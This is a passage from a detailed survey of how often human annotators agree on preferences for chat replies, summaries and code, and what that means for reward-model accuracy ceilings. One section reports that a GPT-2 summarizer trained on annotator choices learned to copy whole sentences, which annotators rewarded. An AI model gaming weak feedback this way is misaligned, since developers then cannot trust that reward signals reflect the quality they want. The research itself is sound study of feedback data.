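Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a request is harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal risks, which makes it safer. The other answers in full, which makes it more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked. An annotator who has to choose the better reply overall must decide how much weight to give each quality.

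The Peking University researchers tested whether annotators are more consistent when they judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the usual procedure, annotators first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the replies to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For comparison, the researchers had annotators give a single overall preference on the replies from the project's first round.

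With separate questions, annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. With one question they agreed 61.65% of the time.

A conflict between criteria could produce the drop. Suppose annotators would agree on about 68% of pairs if they always used the same criterion, but split evenly whenever helpfulness and safety pointed to different replies. Overall agreement would then fall to 61.65% if the criteria conflicted on about a third of the pairs. That share is plausible because many of the prompts came from collections of safety-related questions. In ordinary chat, where few requests are dangerous, asking about helpfulness and safety separately would probably improve agreement less.

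When annotators label helpfulness and harm separately, developers have to resolve the conflict between them by deciding how to combine the two scores. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping expected harm below a limit. Disagreement about how to weigh the two no longer appears in the labels, but someone still has to weigh them when setting the limit.

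The researchers learned from early discussions with the annotation firm that people might find the artificial division between helpfulness and harmlessness hard to understand, so they wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the difference between the two rankings.

The same project reports much higher agreement between annotators and researchers. The annotation firm started with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. The researchers then inspected at least 10% of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. With the single overall question, the researchers' approval rate fell below 80%.

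But the 90% approval rate is weak evidence that annotators would choose what a researcher would have chosen without seeing their answer. Two people who each match the same set of answers on 90% of pairs must match each other on at least 80%, because each departs from those answers on only 10%. Agreement of 69% is well below this, so the 90% cannot describe independent labelling of the same pairs by the same people. The inspections may have included the harm categories, which could be easier to agree on than the rankings. The firm's own reviewers had also checked each batch first. And if the inspectors could see the annotator's choice, they might have approved either choice on a close pair.

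### Why harmlessness can be easier or harder to judge

In the Peking study, annotators agreed slightly less often on safety than on helpfulness. But in *RMB*, a benchmark for testing reward models (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), they agreed much more often on harmlessness (86%) than on helpfulness (70%).

These annotators were students paid per label. Three of them independently judged each pair in a random sample of 200, drawn from the new benchmark and an older one, RewardBench, and they could not declare a tie. If the sample contained equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, the 16-point gap would be nearly three standard errors wide. The 2.5-point gap in the Peking study has no margin of error and could easily be noise, so the 86% is the result that most needs explaining.

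It is unclear whether the percentages measure the average agreement between two of the three annotators or the share of reply pairs on which all three chose the same reply. If 70% is the average between two annotators, all three agreed on only 55% of reply pairs. If all three agreed on 70%, two randomly chosen annotators would agree on 80%. For harmlessness, if all three agreed on 86%, two randomly chosen annotators would agree on about 91%. Agreement is much higher for harmlessness under either reading.

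The way each team built its pairs probably explains much of this. The Peking team ranked several replies from a single model, varying only how randomly it chose its words. Many of its pairs therefore contain two safe replies or two unsafe ones, and it is hard to say which of two sets of instructions for the same crime is worse. Zhou and colleagues used 14 models, from some of the strongest of their time to a small one with 1.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired only replies with different scores, which removed the pairs GPT-4 couldn't separate. But they also excluded pairs with gaps of 2.5 points or more, to keep the benchmark from becoming too easy.

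The same score rule did not produce high agreement on helpfulness. Safety differs because it often has a visible dividing line. When one reply refuses to explain how to make a weapon and the other explains it, hardly anyone hesitates. Helpfulness rarely has such a clear line. Suppose, using invented numbers, that annotators agreed on 95% of the pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, and on 60% of the pairs where both replies were safe or both were unsafe. Agreement would be 66.5% if about a fifth of the pairs were of the first kind, and 86% if about three quarters were. The mix of pairs could therefore account for both results with no difference between the annotators.

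The comparison with RewardBench supports this explanation. RewardBench's safety pairs mostly compare a refusal with a harmful answer, while *RMB* also includes pairs in which both replies are harmless and one is better. Zhou and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with GPT-4's harmlessness scores 89% of the time on RewardBench and 78% on *RMB*. For helpfulness, agreement was about 75% on both. So a clearer difference between the two replies made safety judgements more predictable, at least as measured by agreement with GPT-4.

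A shared list of hints probably also raised the measured agreement, because it made the students' judgements less independent. Before choosing a reply, the students read a list of features that a good reply to that prompt should have, and picked the five they found most important. GPT-4 had written up to five of the features and Claude 3 Opus had written five more. The effect could well be stronger for harmlessness, because the instructions for writing those features included politely refusing dangerous requests, which is often enough to decide which reply is less harmful. The helpfulness features could include accuracy, completeness and brevity, which the students had to weigh against one another.

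Annotators in the Peking study had the 14 categories instead, which help them decide whether a reply is safe, but not whether a reply that insults an ethnic group is worse than one that explains how to steal a car. Such a checklist would raise agreement on pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, but do little for other pairs.

### What ties do to the figures

All the figures from *RMB* come from forced choices. Many other studies let people say that two replies are equally good.

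Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people they describe as experts. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, role-play, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up that depends on the first answer. For example, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. These votes produced the agreement rates already mentioned, 81% without ties and 63% with them.

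The 81% agreement is high for open-ended questions, but the benchmark's questions were meant to separate strong chatbots from weak ones, and the six chatbots compared differed a good deal in ability. Choosing between two replies is easy when one gets an arithmetic problem right and the other gets it wrong.

*Rating Roulette* (2025) recalculated agreement on MT-Bench and found 82.7% raw agreement but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478. It attributes the difference to chance agreement and suggests that raw agreement may be misleading. Chance agreement can't fully explain the difference if the two options were equally common, because 82.7% agreement would then give an alpha of about 0.65. An alpha of 0.478 would require one option to win about 79% of the time. Alternatively, the alpha may have included ties while the raw figure did not. With three equally common answers, 63% agreement gives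 an alpha of about 0.45, close to the reported value.

### Scoring one reply at a time

Developers usually ask people to compare two replies because they expect comparisons to be more reliable than scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness task and half from the harmlessness task. They recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course. Two students labelled each pair, and each student judged the same material in two formats at different times. In one, they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies, chose A, B or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large.

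The researchers gave an hour of training but deliberately kept the instructions vague, asking about "quality" without defining it. Their examples covered helpfulness, harm and invented facts, so a student judging a red-teaming conversation had to decide what mattered most, much as the Peking annotators did with the single question.

| | Scores converted to a preference | Direct choice between two replies |
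|---|---|---|
| Same answer, counting "neither" as an answer | 54% | 59% |
| Same answer, or at least one "neither" | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

By the strict count, agreement was five points higher when the students compared replies directly, but by the lenient count it was five points higher when they scored each reply separately. The kappas were almost equal. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that they have no evidence that comparisons are easier or less ambiguous than scores. Scores can tie, which is a drawback for a developer who needs a winner for every pair, but the students picked opposite winners on only 14% of pairs when scoring, compared with 19% when comparing directly.

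Nearly all of the gap between the 59% and InstructGPT's 72.6% comes from treating ties differently. Students answered "neither" 20% of the time. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that both students chose the same reply on about 50% of the pairs and opposite replies on 19%, and that at least one chose "neither" on the remaining 31%. When both picked a winner, they therefore agreed about 72% of the time. This comparison is still slightly generous because it leaves out the ties.

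The students were not very consistent with themselves either. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by the same student's scores on 60% of the pairs and was the opposite on 12%. When two different students chose directly, they picked opposite winners on 19% of the pairs. So a good part of the disagreement between people also appears within one person when the question changes.

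Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as a sign that scores and comparisons measure related but different things. Another explanation is that the students were inconsistent. No student answered the same question twice, so the study can't show how often they would have changed their minds if the format had stayed the same.

They also looked for pairs that were hard in both formats. They called an item ambiguous if two students' answers differed by three points or more, which was true of about 10% of the separately scored replies and 13% of the compared pairs. Removing those items raised weighted kappa from 0.48 to 0.70 for scores and from 0.43 to 0.72 for comparisons. The increase is partly automatic, because removing the items with the most disagreement is bound to raise measured agreement.

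The two sets of ambiguous items overlapped by only about 25%, and the researchers infer that difficulty depends more on the task format than on the pair. This inference is shaky because each pair had just two labels in each format. On a pair that divides people, two students may happen to agree in one format and disagree in the other, so the overlap would be low even if the same pairs were hard both times. Pooling all four judgements of each pair raised alpha for the graded preferences only from 0.44 to 0.45.

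### Visitors and experts on Chatbot Arena

In all the studies so far, people judged replies to requests that researchers gave them or paid them to write. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors ask their own questions. Two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes before learning their names. Visitors can vote for either model, declare a tie, or say that both replies are bad. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, according to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*.

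Visitors who vote on replies to their own questions know what they wanted, which removes one source of error that InstructGPT's annotators faced when they had to guess a stranger's intention from the prompt. But only one visitor votes on each conversation, so the votes alone don't show how often people agree.

Chiang and colleagues therefore asked experts to judge a sample of the same conversations. The experts agreed with the visitors on 72% to 83% of them, depending on the expert and on which two models had answered. Two experts agreed with each other on 79.4% for one pair of models and 89.8% for another. The researchers attribute the lower agreement with visitors mainly to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That is plausible, but an expert reading someone else's conversation can also misjudge what the visitor wanted, and two experts could agree because they both misjudged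 it.

The two expert figures differ by ten points even though the task and the website were the same, which again shows how much agreement depends on which replies people compare. Many of the studies differ from each other by a similar amount.

The table below uses the formula for two options to convert the inter-annotator agreement figures into the range of possible accuracy ceilings for a reward model. It omits Anthropic's 63% because that figure measures agreement between annotators and researchers.

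| Study | Annotators and question | Agreement | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened contractors, overall preference | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened contractors, overall preference | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| Dai and colleagues | Tested annotators, helpfulness | 69.0% | 69–81% |
| Dai and colleagues | Tested annotators, safety | 66.5% | 67–79% |
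| Dai and colleagues | Tested annotators, one overall question | 61.7% | 62–74% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Experts, better answer, ties left out | 81% | 81–89% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Students with hints, helpfulness | 70% | 70–82% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Students with hints, harmlessness | 86% | 86–92% |
| Chiang and colleagues | Two experts, two match-ups of models | 79.4% and 89.8% | 79–88% and 90–95% |
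| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Students, quality, ties left out | about 72% | 72–83% |

A reward model score of 80% would be suspiciously good on the single-question labels in the Peking study, because it is above their highest possible ceiling. The same score would be mediocre on MT-Bench without ties, where it is below the lowest possible ceiling.

All of these replies came from models from 2024 or earlier, and annotators may agree less on replies from newer models. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model became less accurate on pairs in which it rated both replies highly. They suggest that good replies are harder to tell apart, and also that such pairs have similar scores and were rare in the training data. People would also find good replies harder to tell apart. Their standards may have changed too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people have become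 more demanding, using Arena votes cast by a changing public over many months on fixed versions of models. If so, two visitors could disagree about the same pair of replies simply because they voted a year apart.

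## How often do annotators agree on which summary is better?

Two people who compare the same pair of summaries choose the same one about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, which is similar to the rate for chat replies. The most detailed evidence comes from two OpenAI projects, a year apart, in which people judged summaries of Reddit posts. In the later project, researchers trained and supervised the annotators much more closely.

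### Choosing the best of four

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Scale AI annotators read each text with four summaries and chose the best one. Two people guessing among four options agree 25% of the time, compared with 50% for two options, so the agreement rates look low beside those for pairs.

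To check the labels, two of the researchers answered a sample of 100 questions that annotators had already answered. According to the appendix, on Reddit posts the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, annotators agreed with each other 46% of the time, and a researcher agreed with an annotator 38% of the time. Corrected for chance, these figures become 0.48, 0.28 and 0.17. The main text gives 46% for agreement between researchers and annotators, but it probably uses the figure for agreement among annotators by mistake, because its figure for another task also matches the appendix's figure for annotators among themselves.

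The annotators were probably looking for something different from the researchers, since carelessness alone would not produce this pattern. If they had judged exactly as the researchers did but guessed on about a quarter of the questions, they would have agreed with one another 46% of the time, as they did, but with the researchers about 52% of the time. Their measured agreement with the researchers was 38%, with a margin of 5 points.

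Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators were checking for copied sentences. The instructions penalised invented information but not copying, and annotators could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the original. After training on the annotators' choices, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Most of the copied summaries were accurate (26 out of 30 for Reddit), but the researchers had wanted more than accuracy. Copying may explain only part of the low agreement, since the 100 questions used summaries from the untrained model, which copied less.

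Quality control could have made the problem worse. Scale AI tested its freelancers on questions where several of its trusted annotators agreed, and dropped those who did badly. This favoured freelancers who shared the trusted annotators' habits, whether or not the researchers shared them.

### Training annotators to judge like the researchers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this mismatch. They switched to pairs of summaries and collected about 65,000 comparisons. Before hiring most of the annotators, they compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements and wrote instructions. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity and matching the post's style. The researchers gave no fixed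 rule for weighing one quality against another, and told annotators they would learn to do this through practice.

New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of pairs. For some pairs, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

Before reading the post, annotators wrote down what each summary in a pair seemed to mean. These "naive interpretations" exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post, when a reader can fill in what a vague summary leaves out. Annotators then read the post and recorded on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

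Most pairs went to a single annotator, but 10–20% of each annotator's work came from a shared pool. This let the researchers measure agreement and show annotators where they differed. The researchers also labelled some pairs themselves, answered questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest annotators.

On one subset, annotators agreed with the researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time (± standard error). Both summaries in each pair came from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model. The figures exclude pairs where either person had no preference.

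The 4-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points, so it doesn't show that the annotators understood the task better than the researchers. If the two figures were exact, annotators would have to agree with each other on at least 82% of these pairs, by the inequality that links agreement within and between two groups. Across the training data they agreed on only 72%. If all the true rates on the subset were about 75%, chance could easily have produced the reported figures.

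Stiennon and colleagues estimate that annotators agreed with researchers 73 ± 3% of the time over the whole training dataset. The annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, which puts the accuracy ceiling for a reward model between 72% and 83%. On news articles, they agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 67% to 79%.

Chance-corrected agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 0.17 in the 2019 project to about 0.46 in this one, while agreement among researchers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. The two projects used different formats and models, so only the large change is meaningful. Closer supervision seems to have helped annotators agree with researchers about as well as researchers agree with each other.

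Annotators' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest pairs contained two summaries from the same model after reinforcement learning, and the easiest pairs contained a weaker model's summary and a human-written one. Researchers' agreement with each other also varied, from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80% on the easiest. Difficulty alone can therefore change agreement by about 15 points, which leaves a smaller role for differences in skill.

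### What a vote of three gains

Stiennon and colleagues took a majority vote of three annotators on pairs that had enough labels. Single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and majority labels 77%.

The size of this gain is a clue to why annotators disagreed. If annotators and researchers flipped labels independently, at the same rate on every pair, 72% agreement would imply a flip rate of 17%, and a majority of three annotators would match a researcher on 78% of pairs. If everyone instead agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the majority would match a researcher on only 72%.

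The observed 77% is much closer to the prediction for independent flips, but a mixture of the two explanations fits just as well. The table assumes that some pairs are evenly split and the rest share one flip rate, chosen so that single labels still match 72% of the time.

| Pairs that are evenly split | Flip rate on the other pairs | Majority of three matches researcher | Accuracy ceiling against single labels |
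|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 78% | 83% |
| 20% | 13% | 77% | 80% |
| 40% | 7% | 75% | 76% |
| 56% | 0% | 72% | 72% |

With a fifth of the pairs evenly split, the prediction is 77%, which is what Stiennon and colleagues found. They give no margin of error for the gain, and an error of two points would make it plausible that 40% of the pairs were evenly split. So random mistakes probably caused a good part of the disagreement, but we can't tell from this test how many pairs had no clear winner.

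The table is also calculated as if each researcher were another annotator. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so it is reasonable to assume that the two groups have similar flip rates, but they may have favoured different summaries on some pairs. On those pairs, voting would make the annotators' label less likely to match the researchers' choice, which would hide part of the gain from voting on other pairs. Annotators also discussed difficult comparisons in the chat room and may have influenced each other, in which case their three votes would add less information than independent ones. Either problem would make the table overstate the share of evenly split pairs.

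For one published pair of summaries, more votes would hardly help settle which is better. A woman planning her wedding writes that she might cry while trying on dresses, because her mother left when she was 14, and that this could offend her future mother-in-law. She is also struggling to get her bridal party together. Summary A covers both the dresses and the bridal party, but adds that she is unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never says. Summary B is accurate, but covers only the crying and the mother-in-law.

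Four annotators chose A and three chose B. If all annotators were split in that proportion, a panel of three would choose A 61% of the time, compared with 57% for one person. Stiennon and colleagues picked this pair from ten divided ones to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

### Agreement after discussion

When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) advise caution about this figure in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, citing psychological research in which the wish to conform led groups to agree without necessarily judging better.

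Discussion could raise agreement to 95% by exposing mistakes, such as a summary that confuses the boyfriend with the brother, or by leading the less confident person to give in on a matter of taste. Having two separate groups discuss the same pairs could show which happens more. The groups' final answers should match far more than 73% of the time if discussion mostly uncovers mistakes, but only about as often as those of two people working alone if each group adopts the taste of its most confident member. Either way, the 95% is not a ceiling on accuracy, because the labels are not independent.

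Hagendorff and Fabi would rather settle the criteria before labelling starts, and they suggest accuracy, coverage, condensation and fluency. Annotators would then practise on deliberately tricky summaries, with feedback after each one, and start the real task only after rating at least ten adequately. The experts would also have to reach a set level of agreement among themselves before their labels become the standard. These steps would probably raise agreement, but some of the increase would come from annotators learning the same convention for pairs like the wedding post.

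### Changing the interface

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tested whether a better interface would help annotators agree. Six Google annotators, each with at least six months' experience of judging summaries, used two interfaces on 500 documents each. In the old one, they chose the best of five summaries. The new one, which the researchers designed with the annotators, was easier to read and could highlight every occurrence of a chosen word in the article and summaries.

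Average kappa fell from 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one. If annotators chose the five options equally often, those values correspond to raw agreement of about 67% and 57%, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The new interface also let annotators rank as many of the top summaries as they liked instead of choosing one, so the fall in agreement does not show that highlighting harms judgement. Gooding and colleagues attribute the fall to the extra effort of ranking and the annotators' lack of practice with the new screen. Kappa over the last 100 annotations was 0.52, which fits the second explanation, although it was still below the old level.

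All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it and another highlighted 509 words. The researchers suspect that the annotators felt obliged to praise the tool because Google employed them. The logs were more informative than the feedback. They also recorded how often annotators changed their top choice, which was related to how well they agreed. A developer could track these changes to find difficult pairs without paying for extra labels.

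Highlighting might not produce agreement even with practice, because people disagree about which parts of a text matter. In *HighRES* (2019), people highlighted the important words in news articles before anyone judged a summary. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected statistic for several annotators), was no higher than 0.32 on any article and as low as 0.04.

### Asking narrower questions

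Ziegler and colleagues thought that averaging more labels would not fully solve the problem of ambiguous tasks. They proposed asking for something less ambiguous, such as a description of what is wrong with a summary. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst but still agree that each has found a real one.

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke a human-written reference summary into short facts, which they call atomic content units, and asked annotators only whether each fact appeared in a model's summary. For comparison, people from the same pool rated summaries of 100 news articles on a scale of 1 to 5, using three broader methods.

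| What annotators judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Whether a listed fact appears in the summary | 0.75 |
| How similar the content is to the reference summary | 0.27 |
| How well the summary covers the article's important content | 0.22 |
| How good the summary seems without the article | 0.35 |

The fairest comparison is between 0.75 and 0.27, because both figures come from questions about how closely a summary matches the reference. The difference is large, even allowing for the larger and more varied set of summaries behind the 0.75.

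Part of the improvement comes from having the researchers write all the facts, which leaves the annotators with one less decision to make. The researchers admit that different people might write different lists, and *QAPyramid* (2024) says that the definition of an atomic content unit remains ambiguous. If two researchers split the same reference differently, annotators could agree perfectly on each list and the two lists could still rank the summaries differently, a disagreement that the 0.75 does not measure.

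Different summaries also scored well on the narrow question. GPT-3's summaries received the highest average rating for covering the article, 3.76 out of 5, but contained only 27% of the listed facts, the lowest share of the four models in that comparison. Across 12 other summarisation systems, the fact scores (adjusted for length) had a correlation of −0.09 with the coverage ratings, so they were almost no help in predicting which system people would rate highly. A reward model trained on the fact labels would have cleaner data, but it would learn to reproduce one writer's choice of content.

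In a small sample of around 20 articles, four annotators' coverage ratings correlated more strongly with their own ratings of the same summaries made without the article (0.40) than with other people's coverage ratings (0.19). This suggests that annotators brought lasting tastes to the task, and more careful reading would not remove disagreements caused by taste. One such taste was for length, as systems that wrote longer summaries tended to receive higher ratings.

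Annotators agree less on narrow questions when the source text does not state the answer clearly. In *MAPLE* (2026), a dataset of medical trial summaries, annotators consider one aspect of a trial at a time. Kappa was at least 0.93 for funding, registration and blinding (whether participants knew which treatment they received), which trial reports state almost word for word. It was only 0.44 for the comparator, the treatment that the new one is tested against. In trials of combined treatments, the report may not make clear which group is the comparator, so annotators can disagree even though the question sounds purely factual.

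Raw agreement on factual consistency can also be misleading, because annotators often agree by chance. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that in SummEval, a widely used dataset of rated summaries, 89% of consistency ratings were the top score of 5, while coherence ratings were spread across the scale. Chance agreement is therefore about 80% for consistency, against 25% for coherence, and raw agreement of 90% on consistency would give a kappa of only about 0.5.

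Several narrow questions can cover more of what makes a text good than one can. In *Argument-Based Comparative Question Answering Evaluation Benchmark* (2025), people scored model-written comparisons of two things on 15 criteria. On 123 answers that two people scored, alpha was 0.75 for the total and 0.71 on average. Adding up the scores fixes the weight of each criterion in advance, so annotators don't have to decide how much each one counts.

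### Summaries from current models

Some recent agreement figures are high, even though current models all write fluent summaries, which may be as hard to tell apart as good chat replies. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people judge summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one written by a person. Three annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked all six. Alpha for the ratings ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, depending on the criterion and the dataset, and from 0.72 to 0.78 for faithfulness.

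But the researchers selected annotators for agreement, accepting only the 167 of 787 candidates who passed a test comparing their ratings with an expert's. During the study, they reminded annotators of the rules whenever alpha fell below 0.70 and excluded anyone whose ratings drifted too far from the others'. They calculated the final alphas after those exclusions. The results show how consistent a selected and closely managed group can be, but they are weak evidence of how much agreement a developer would get from ordinary annotators.

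The study gives no agreement figure for the overall ranking, its closest equivalent to a preference label. Annotators ranked the human-written summary above a model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, so including the human-written summary probably made some comparisons easier. Agreement could be lower on pairs of model summaries alone.

Choosing the better summary overall still means weighing some qualities of these summaries against others. People rated the human summaries higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points, but lower than GPT-5.4's and Claude's for coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues argue that when annotators are asked only one overall question, they can miss gaps in content because a summary is fluent. Their own annotators nevertheless ranked the human summaries first overall, perhaps because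 rating each quality separately made them pay more attention to content.

*References Matter* (2025) found the opposite preference. Its three annotators, all master's students in computational linguistics, typically rated model summaries above human-written ones. GPT-4o scored highest for consistency but lowest for coherence and relevance, and the students picked it least often among the models. It would have ranked first if they had judged only factual consistency. The two studies used different documents and human writers, so the conflicting results need not mean that the annotators had different standards.

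Agreement figures depend on the statistic used. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures agreement by comparing the spread of ratings with the largest possible spread. On this index, agreement was 0.84 overall but 0.68 for the clarity of summaries. The index does not correct for chance, and people rating at random on a five-point scale would score about 0.5, so 0.68 is a weaker result than it looks.

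In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated a language model's summaries and other descriptions of court decisions. They gave exactly the same score between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the question, but nearly everything received the same high rating, which made kappa unstable. This kind of agreement is of little use for preference data, because annotators who both give two summaries a 5 agree perfectly without saying which is better.

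## How reliably do programmers and tests judge which code is correct?

Researchers can run code against tests to label it as correct or incorrect. These execution labels let them measure how often programmers judge code correctly, as well as how often programmers agree with each other. Studies of chat replies and summaries can seldom measure both. Tests are fallible too, because they can pass a broken program or fail a working one.

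### Developers against known answers

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, asked 18 software developers to compare pairs of programs whose quality the researchers had already established. Two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, nearly all had programmed for more than two years, and 43% rated their Python as advanced. Three developers judged each pair, and their majority vote decided the answer. The resulting benchmark, CodePrefBench, has 1,219 pairs with a known answer.

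Of these pairs, 660 test correctness. Each contains a human-written solution to a short programming exercise and a language model's solution that failed the exercise's tests, which are extensive enough to catch subtle bugs. Another 352 pairs test efficiency. Both programs in each pair are correct, but the better one needs fewer processor instructions. The last 207 pairs test security. In each, a static analyser (software that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it) found a weakness in one program. The other program is GPT-4o's repaired version, which the analyser cleared.

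The majority label scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. Each label took 7.8 minutes on average, with correctness taking 6.8 minutes and efficiency and security about 9 each. Three labels for one pair cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage, which few professional developers would accept. At the same speed, labelling each of the 65,000 summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected once would take about 8,500 hours.

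A score of 59.7% on security looks barely better than tossing a coin, but it mostly reflects how the benchmark counts ties.

### Wrong or undecided?

A right answer earns one point on CodePrefBench, a wrong answer earns none, and an undecided vote earns half a point. The published scores come with a range in brackets equal to half the share of undecided pairs. For correctness the range is ±9.4, so the majority was undecided on 18.8% of pairs. Taking the 9.4 points for ties away from the score of 84.9% leaves 75.5% of pairs on which the majority was right, and the remaining 5.7% were wrong. The same subtraction works for the other two questions:

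| | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Wrong, leaving out undecided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 7% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 22% |
| Security | 22.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% | 13% |

The developers made most of their wrong choices when judging efficiency. When judging security, they seldom chose the less secure program, but they saw no difference in three out of four pairs.

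Programmers can easily form a definite but mistaken view about speed, because speed can depend on things that the code doesn't show. In one of the efficiency pairs, the faster program calls a built-in Python function, and the slower one writes out the same search as a loop. The built-in function is faster because Python's developers optimised it in another language, which a reader has to know already.

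If a team trains a reward model on such labels, the noise depends on how it handles undecided pairs. If it drops them, the flip rates are those in the last column. If it makes annotators choose and they guess, the rates rise to about 15% for correctness, 25% for efficiency and 40% for security. Dropping undecided pairs therefore looks much better for security, but it leaves only about 54 of the 207 pairs. These contain the weaknesses that ordinary programmers recognise, and the reward model would learn nothing from the rest. The 13% flip rate for security is also imprecise, since it comes from about seven wrong answers.

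The developers' confidence ratings would not have helped to find the bad labels. Nobody reported low confidence on any of the three questions. On security, 81% of the ratings were "high" and the rest "very high", even though in most answers the developers rated a program with a known weakness as equal to one without it.

Some unanimous answers were wrong. One security pair contains two ways of looking up a running process by its number. The first passes the number to the operating system's command shell, so an attacker who controls the number can add a command of their own. The second prevents this by starting the lookup program directly. All three developers preferred the first. In a correctness pair, the task involved counting lower-case letters, and all three overlooked the words "lower-case". Because the developers agreed on both pairs, no agreement statistic could have revealed these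 mistakes.

Shared mistakes also make it hard to work out how accurate one developer is, because Liu and colleagues published only the majority's results. If we ignore ties and assume the three developers make errors independently, a majority that is wrong about correctness 7% of the time implies that each developer is wrong about 16% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, each would be wrong 7% of the time. The true rate is probably between the two, and a dataset with one label per pair would have that rate of noise rather than the majority's.

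The security standard also rests on assumptions that an annotator might reasonably reject. One original request described the weak program and asked for a SHA-1 hash, a digital fingerprint that is no longer considered safe. The repaired program used the stronger SHA-256, which wasn't what the user had asked for. The researchers replaced such requests with more general ones. Even then, a developer who assumed the fingerprint only had to catch accidental damage to a file could fairly call the two programs equally secure. Some of the 74% may be ties of this kind, but nobody checked how many.

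These pairs are tidier than most training data because the researchers left out pairs without a clear winner and removed comments from the code. A real batch of model-written programs contains many pairs in which both work or both fail, and for those "no difference" would be the right answer, at least on correctness.

### Which program would you use?

CodePrefBench has a fourth part, in which the developers simply chose the program they would use. The researchers took 309 programming tasks, generated eight solutions to each with the model DeepSeek V2, and kept the two solutions whose text differed most. Three developers judged each pair and could skip it if they thought the programs were tied. Only 145 pairs, or 47%, had no conflicting preferences.

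This survival rate gives a rough estimate of agreement. When three people each choose between two options, either all three agree or only one of the three pairs of people does. If all three developers agreed on 47% of the tasks and every dropped task was a real conflict, two randomly chosen developers agreed about 65% of the time. If the researchers dropped some tasks because of ties, agreement among developers who did pick a winner was higher.

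The remaining 145 pairs are the easy ones. A reward model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it would predict one developer's choice on the full set of tasks, where developers may have disagreed partly because their tastes in code style differ.

### Votes from people who ran the programs

Reading code is a poor way to judge a game or a web page. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that works like Chatbot Arena but also runs the code. A visitor asks for a program, and two models each write one. The site shows the results together once both programs have finished running, so that the faster model gains no advantage. The visitor can play the game, click through the page or edit the code before voting. Over five months the site collected about 14,000 conversations, of which 4,731 had a vote, at least two rounds of requests and code that someone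 had run.

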